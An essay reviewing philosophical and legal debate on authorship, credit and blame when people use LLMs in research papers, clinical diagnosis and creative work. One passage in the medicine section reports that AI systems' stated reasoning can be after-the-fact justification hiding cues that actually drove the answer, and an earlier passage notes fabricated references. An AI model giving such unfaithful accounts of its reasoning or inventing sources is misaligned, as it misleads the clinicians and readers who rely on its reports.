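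One objection to the second premise is that Smith trains a young researcher and Jones does not. Hurshman and colleagues agree that the lack of training is a loss and might justify discouraging LLM use, but they deny that mentoring is part of a person's contribution to a paper. They add that researchers who cannot afford a postdoc might benefit from an artificial collaborator.

Another objection draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that communicating means intending others to grasp one's meaning and to recognize that intention. An LLM has no such intention, so perhaps its text has no author. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors reply that Jones has the intention, since she prompts the LLM, reviews the result and endorses it as what she wants to say. They concede that this probably makes her less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone, but no less of one than Smith.

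The most important difference between the two professors is how reliable their help is. Hurshman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of medical papers written by ChatGPT, in which only 7% of the references were real and accurate, while 47% did not exist. They note that newer models make far fewer such mistakes but still make some. Smith can hope that a human postdoc will not invent a source, but Jones cannot assume that of the LLM, so she has to check more to be equally confident in her paper.

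The LLM also cannot answer for its share of the work. If someone questions a passage the postdoc wrote, Smith can ask him where it came from, and the postdoc shares responsibility for it. Jones has nobody to share responsibility with, so she may have to vouch for every part of the paper herself. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that if she does this properly, she may in some sense be more of an author than Smith. This also clarifies the 2024 slogan about neither lowering nor raising the standard. Both professors have to guarantee that the paper is accurate, but doing so takes Jones more work.

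The argument succeeds for Jones, the user in the example, who checks everything. Hurshman and colleagues say that some careless users are not authors, because authorship requires critical review. They also list reasons to expect carelessness, including the pressure to publish and the possibility that people who rely on LLMs will lose the ability to criticize the models' output. But they insist that these are reasons to discourage the practice and do not rule out authorship for a careful user.

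Some editors would still refuse Jones's paper. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* reports a consensus process with 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals, or their delegates. They accepted limited help from LLMs, with full disclosure and human verification, but ruled out using them to generate original ideas or entire manuscripts. Hurshman and colleagues could accept such a ban. Their argument implies only that the editors cannot defend it by saying Jones did not do an author's work, unless they would also remove Smith's name.

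### Whether authors must answer for everything

Smith's claim to authorship also depends on her answering for the whole paper, and Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, doubts that real senior authors can do this. In large medical studies, one person may understand the statistics, another the laboratory work and a third the patients at a single hospital. Often nobody can verify that all the data were sound and that each part supports the conclusion. If the ICMJE's accountability condition requires an author to answer for all of this, it excludes many people now listed as authors in medical journals, some of which, Levy points out, are ICMJE members. If the condition requires only the ability to set up procedures for checking the work, a research coordinator who had no part in the study could meet it.

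Levy describes three options. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case they may have to recognize AIs as authors. They could enforce it strictly and create a lesser status for everyone who does not meet it, though many important papers would then have no author. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would keep most current human authors and exclude AIs. Levy does not choose between these in the article, but in an earlier blog post, *AI Authorship*, called it arbitrary to demand of machines what we do not demand of humans.

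The third option fits the model statement of 2024, in which authors assume responsibility for "their contributions". How well the vetting criterion withstands Levy's objection depends on how we read it. A large team can divide the work if each claim needs only some author who can guarantee it, but the objection applies in full if one author must guarantee all the claims. The summary in Cherwell's *New guidelines on AI usage in academic work emphasise human responsibility* (2024) suggests the stricter reading, with at least one researcher taking responsibility for each substantive claim and piece of evidence.

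Hurshman and colleagues reply to Levy that some human should still be accountable for each part of a paper, and that a senior author might answer for the collaborators' trustworthiness without rechecking their statistics. This reply helps Smith more than Jones, because a person who works alone with an LLM must answer for every part that nobody else answers for.

### Authorship as a threshold or a matter of degree

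Nyholm, who co-wrote the 2023 paper but not the one about Smith and Jones, is less generous to LLM users. In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, he summarized the thesis of a forthcoming book, that the less a person does and the more the AI does, the weaker the person's claim to be the author. Someone who outsources the planning, drafting and writing may only "kind of" be an author. Since Nyholm does not think it makes sense to call the AI an author either, some texts will have none. The 2023 paper makes a similar point about intellectual property, where a work has no author if the human input is too small.

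Nyholm's view seems to follow from the credit–blame asymmetry, on which people who contribute little deserve little credit. An LLM wrote every word of Jones's paper, but counting her as its author is still compatible with the asymmetry if authorship is a threshold and credit is a matter of degree. Jones passes the threshold because she meets the four conditions. She may still deserve less credit than a colleague who wrote a similar paper alone, and she is fully open to blame if she let an invented reference through. Hurshman and colleagues do not set out this reading, but it fits their concession that she is probably less of an author than a solo writer.

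On this reading, the asymmetry also arises without AI. Smith delegated the writing too, so she deserves less credit than a solo writer and can still be to blame for errors she should have caught. The asymmetry is sharper with an LLM because it replaces the other person who could share the blame.

A byline shows who met the threshold for authorship, but not how much each person contributed. Smith appears last, after her postdoc, while Jones appears as the only author, so Jones seems to have done more. Hurshman and colleagues find this unfair to Smith and see it as a practical reason to list the LLM as an author. They grant that LLMs lack the intentions needed for real credit or blame, but argue that an LLM can play the same role in producing a paper as a human co-author. They do not recommend a policy.

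This departs from the 2023 advice to acknowledge LLMs without listing them as authors, and from the ICMJE's current rule. It also faces what Nyholm calls the "elusive author problem". Successive messages in one chat may go to different data centres and different versions of a model, so it is unclear what the name in the byline would refer to. A statement of who did what could make the record accurate without listing an author that cannot answer readers' letters.

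### A proof that no person could read

All these proposals assume that a person can read the text and judge it. A mathematical proof released in 2026 showed that someone can responsibly vouch for a text without reading and judging it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026), it consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that Alpöge did not release a version in ordinary mathematical prose because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

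He wrote the proof with Claude in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

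This guarantees accuracy better than reading does. A human referee who worked through 250,000 pages would miss something, whereas the checkers examined every step. Humans still had to vet the statement of the theorem, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless, but that statement is short enough for experts to read. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends matching the method of verification to the type of claim, and it includes mathematical and computational checks among the possible methods.

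AI also took part in the checking. Claude wrote one of the checkers, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), and both Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run their checks. Lean's own checker and others that Claude had not written also accepted the proof, so the result did not depend entirely on Claude, which would have been worrying. Rubinstein also published his scripts so anyone could repeat the work without having to trust Alpöge, whose employer had gone public the day before.

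Accountability also includes a duty to explain the work, and the checks help much less with that. They establish that the theorem is true, but not why. Within two days, Rubinstein produced a 265-page draft guide with the help of several AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright. A version of the Lean proof with only about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. If a reader asks why some step works, Alpöge may have to investigate like everyone else. This is close to Levy's suggestion that accountability may belong to the scientific community as a whole.

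Alpöge's role partly resembles Jones's. According to Huxiu, he says that he set the direction and Claude proposed the key step. He also guided the work over months. This deserves considerable credit, though less than if he had found the key step himself. But Jones reviewed her whole manuscript, and nobody could have reviewed all of his. If the ICMJE's second condition required a person to read everything, the proof would have no author. It seems more reasonable to let a reliable checker, where one exists, replace reading.

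For most research, no program can do this checking. None can certify that a historian has interpreted a letter fairly or that an ethicist's argument is sound, so Jones still has to read her paper. Even in mathematics, a proof checker verifies only the proof it is given. OpenAI had announced a result on the equations of fluid flow with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond. An author who vouched for the written proof because Lean had accepted the other would have been guaranteeing a text that nobody had checked.

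## Responsibility in medicine and creative work

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so regulators rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering and doesn't specify what the human should do. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) observed that regulators often seem to assume that adding a person will combine the strengths of people and machines, but they thought the person needed a more clearly defined job.

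### Reasons that a clinician can check

Salloch and Eriksen based their answer on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers". They argued that clinicians and patients should interpret a system's output together, and called this co-reasoning. Patients can contribute knowledge to such discussions, although their role is usually to express preferences. If a program rates a woman's risk of falling as high because of a sedative in her records, she may be the only person who knows that she stopped taking it. Clinicians who use a tool vouch for it and for the compromises its designers made, and they can tell the designers what needs to change.

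Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs a part in this process in *Reasons in the Loop*, one of more than a dozen published commentaries. Porsdam Mann therefore makes the application to medical co-reasoning himself. Hurshman and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the commentary, later summarized its argument. An LLM can identify reasons that bear on a decision, and people can then judge whether those reasons are relevant and convincing. The LLM cannot be responsible for the reasons and may not understand them as reasons. For many purposes this does not matter, as long as the reasons are good and a human can confirm that they are.

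Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case that shows how this might work. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of a patient already treated in an emergency department. The model correctly suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the illness. A doctor who had overlooked the lupus could benefit from this suggestion without trusting the model. She could find the disease in the records, confirm from a textbook that it can affect the heart, and order tests. Her reason for suspecting lupus would then be as good as if a colleague had thought of it.

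The 2023 paper had advised against using LLMs for important decisions for the time being, and many medical decisions are important. The two positions are compatible if the LLM only suggests things to consider and the clinician decides. In practice, it is hard to keep these roles separate, because a system that selects which considerations a busy doctor sees has already influenced the decision.

The reasons an AI system gives may also not be the ones that produced its answer. BMJ's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) raises this concern about AMIE, a medical AI system that sets out its reasoning as it works. Some of that reasoning may be after-the-fact justification, and research by Anthropic suggests that such models' answers can depend on cues they do not mention.

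This is less damaging to Porsdam Mann's view than it might seem. Lupus can inflame the heart whatever led the model to mention it, just as a colleague's argument can be good even if he made it to show off. But a clinician also needs to know what the stated reasons leave out. Suppose a system classifies a patient as low-risk because of the ward named in the file, then lists three reassuring facts about the patient's blood pressure. All three may be true and relevant even though the conclusion is wrong. Checking them will not reveal that the system relied on the ward, so the clinician also has to consider what else could be going on, which takes the expertise that the system was meant to supplement.

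### Patients, mechanics and pathology reports

Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, doubted that AI creates any duty to reason together. They compared doctors to car mechanics, who train for four and a half years in Denmark. Drivers know less about gearboxes than their mechanic does, but this inequality is not unjust to them. A mechanic should explain the diagnosis if a customer asks and should respond properly to a polite challenge. But the customer may also leave the car in the morning and collect it in the evening without discussing anything.

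Holm and Ploug argued that, in the same way, patients should be able to get an explanation of AI advice or contest it, but have no obligation to take part in co-reasoning. Doctors may have good reasons to invite patients to take part, but those reasons have nothing to do with AI and would apply equally to a doctor using a stethoscope.

They also rejected Salloch and Eriksen's statement that an explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. A doctor who believed this would tell patients whatever made the system sound reliable and leave out its known weaknesses. That would deceive the patients and make the doctor untrustworthy.

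Their final observation, that the clinician is sometimes the one who needs an explanation, is a bigger problem for Porsdam Mann. Doctors routinely act on pathology and scan reports, often without an easy way to question whoever wrote them, and AI systems may increasingly write them. A surgeon who receives such a report is in much the same position as the car owner. Holm and Ploug would say that this does not in itself wrong her, but she cannot confirm that the report's reasons are good, which *Reasons in the Loop* requires the human to do. She can ask for a second opinion when the report conflicts with what she sees in the patient. Otherwise, the people who tested the system and chose to install it are better placed than she is to answer for its accuracy.

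### When the checker is less accurate than the machine

Even an expert may be a poor judge of a system that outperforms her. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. This diagnostic system uses an "orchestrator" to coordinate a simulated panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system selects questions about the patient's history, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

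The researchers tested the system on simulations of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

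Suppose physicians vetted the system by making their own diagnosis and overruling the system whenever the two differed. The final diagnosis would always be the physician's, and on the hard cases it would be right 36% of the time. Physicians would be right much more often if they accepted every diagnosis the system proposed. Overruling the system helps only if physicians can tell when it is wrong.

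The scores limit how well they could do this by relying on their own diagnoses. If the system and a physician work through the same hundred cases and get 83 and 36 right, the physician can be right where the system is wrong in at most 17 cases. In the best case for the physician, they get all 17 of these right and 19 others, which leaves 64 cases in which the system is right and the physician is wrong. The system would then be right nearly four times as often as the physician when the two disagree. If their errors were independent, it would be right nearly nine times as often.

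A different opinion is therefore a weak reason for a physician to overrule such a system. Physicians have a better reason if they know that a blood result in the file belongs to another patient, or that the patient described the pain differently this morning. They may also accept that the system is probably right but still refuse to operate until a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, since a 17% chance of removing a healthy organ is too high. In these cases, vetting means checking the system's inputs and considering the consequences of an error.

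Confirming a diagnosis is also often easier than thinking of it. The 36% figure measures how often physicians found the answer themselves, not how often they would have recognized it if someone had suggested it. Many physicians who would never have thought of a rare metabolic disease could order the test for it, so co-reasoning may work better than one would expect from the gap between the scores.

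However, doctors do not always make good use of a machine's suggestions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without help from GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors have had more practice since, but the trial suggests that access to better reasoning may not be enough to change a doctor's mind.

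Whether overruling MAI-DxO would be negligent depends on what a reasonable physician should believe about it, and the *Science* study leaves many questions about it unanswered. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. The study used simulated cases and did not measure whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, where patients will interact with it and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

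At present, a physician who considers the system's reasons and rejects them is not negligent merely because the system scored higher on a benchmark. That could change if hospital studies confirm the results. Dismissing the system's diagnosis unread might then be as careless as leaving a scan report unopened. It would also become reasonable in many cases for the physician to accept a diagnosis they could not have worked out themselves, and they might not be to blame at all if it was wrong.

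The asymmetry described in the 2023 paper on credit and blame would apply to a doctor who merely passes on diagnoses from MAI-DxO, although the paper does not discuss clinicians. But good doctors do much more than diagnose, and they would still deserve credit for explaining the illness kindly or noticing that the patient cannot afford the treatment.

### Blame for the nearest clinician

Requiring a clinician to approve every output makes it easy to find someone to blame. Ranisch (2024) names this worry in the title of a commentary, *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?*. A hospital might, for example, buy a program to sort emergency patients by urgency and allow a nurse half a minute to approve each result. If the program was developed on younger patients, it might send home an elderly man who is having a heart attack. The nurse's name would be on the record because she clicked "approve", but she could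 not have examined him properly in that time. The managers who set the pace, and whoever bought the program without testing it on older people, would not appear in the record.

*Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, argues that human oversight in AI-assisted health care offers more reassurance than protection. One reason is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm's output. Another is that oversight designed around a single, neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. The article concludes that current governance places responsibility on individuals and obscures institutions' complicity.

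Porsdam Mann can accept most of this criticism, which was not aimed at him. The 2023 paper gave duties to developers and institutions, and the negligence principle applies to a purchasing committee as much as to a nurse. But the criticism does show that the rule "users must vet" is incomplete unless it states the time, training and information users need. Verdicchio and Perin had reached a similar position in *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022), before the debate about LLMs began. They held that only humans are moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience, and they analysed human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence. The nurse had very little control, so by their standard too it would be hard to place most of the blame on her.

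Some errors will remain even if everyone takes reasonable care. Lang and colleagues (2023) proposed that the people involved in medical AI should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly to blame. Hurshman and colleagues cite them when suggesting that Professor Jones may have to answer for what her LLM wrote. The comparison works better for accountability than for blame, because Jones can promise to investigate a doubtful passage without admitting carelessness. In medicine, the hospital is usually the best party to make such a promise, since it can compensate the family, examine the other cases and withdraw the program. A junior doctor who volunteered could do none of this and would be easy to scapegoat.

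### Works without an author

In creative work, the question of credit also involves money. Porsdam Mann and colleagues address this question in their 2023 paper. They point out that copyright and patents rest on ideas of creativity and invention, and have traditionally protected only what humans make. They distinguish these protections from authors' rights under international human rights law, which include recognition as the author, protection against damaging misrepresentation of the work, and a decent living from it. They write that whether LLM users can obtain intellectual property in a text depends on how much labour or creativity the users show. If the human input is too small, the work has no author. They suggest exploring a separate status of "contributorship" for generated works, along with duties to label them.

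The mention of labour fits their general principle about credit but not American copyright law. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled, in a dispute over a telephone directory, that hard work does not earn copyright without at least a little creativity. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, because he would not give up his claim to the parts that an image generator had made. He reported writing at least 624 prompts.

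The office explained its position more fully in a January 2025 report, which concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. People could still claim copyright in their own words or images that remained visible in the result, their creative changes to it, and their creative arrangement of generated material. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the US Copyright Act requires a human author.

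Other countries have been more willing to treat users as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture from an image generator because the user had made creative choices in selecting and adjusting the prompts and settings. Britain's 1988 copyright act treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a work with no human author as its author. Under that rule, a person could be the legal author of a text after contributing almost nothing to its wording. The claim that such works have no author therefore describes American law well, but legislators can choose a different rule.

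Copyright law and public opinion also treat personalized LLMs differently. In the experiment with Robin's blogpost, people gave Robin more credit when the LLM had learned from Robin's earlier writing. But copyright does not protect a style. A novelist who trained an LLM on her own books could claim copyright in any of her sentences that it repeated, but under the American approach she would have no claim to a new paragraph that only sounded like her.

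People can be to blame for a work that nobody owns. If a publisher sells an AI-generated biography that falsely accuses a living politician of fraud, the publisher may have to pay damages while rivals copy the harmless chapters for free. *What Makes Creation Human?* cites the asymmetry and warns of this sort of double loss.

### Whether a novelist must write the words

Hurshman and colleagues limit their defence of Professor Jones to research. They concede that in literary prose and poetry, putting ideas and images into words is one of the most important things an author does, so using an LLM "might conflict with authorship in a more fundamental way". If Jones gave her LLM the plot of a novel, criticized the draft and approved the revision, she would have done roughly what a demanding editor does, and editors do not usually count as authors of the novels they improve.

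The concession leaves room for many uses of LLMs in literature. A novelist who asks one to check the dates in her plot has still written her book. The concession may not extend to other arts, since a film director can be a film's author without operating the camera. Whether it applies depends on which part of the work people value as the artist's own, and in poetry that is largely the choice of words.

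Public opinion on this question depends partly on how people think of the AI. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied reactions to a portrait that an art collective made with AI and sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool also changed how participants divided responsibility among the humans involved.

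The 2026 experiments by Khan and colleagues on personalized image generators did not cover blame. A fuller test of the asymmetry in art would add a harmful case, such as an AI-generated book cover that closely copies a living illustrator's work, and compare the blame for it with the blame for a hand-painted copy.
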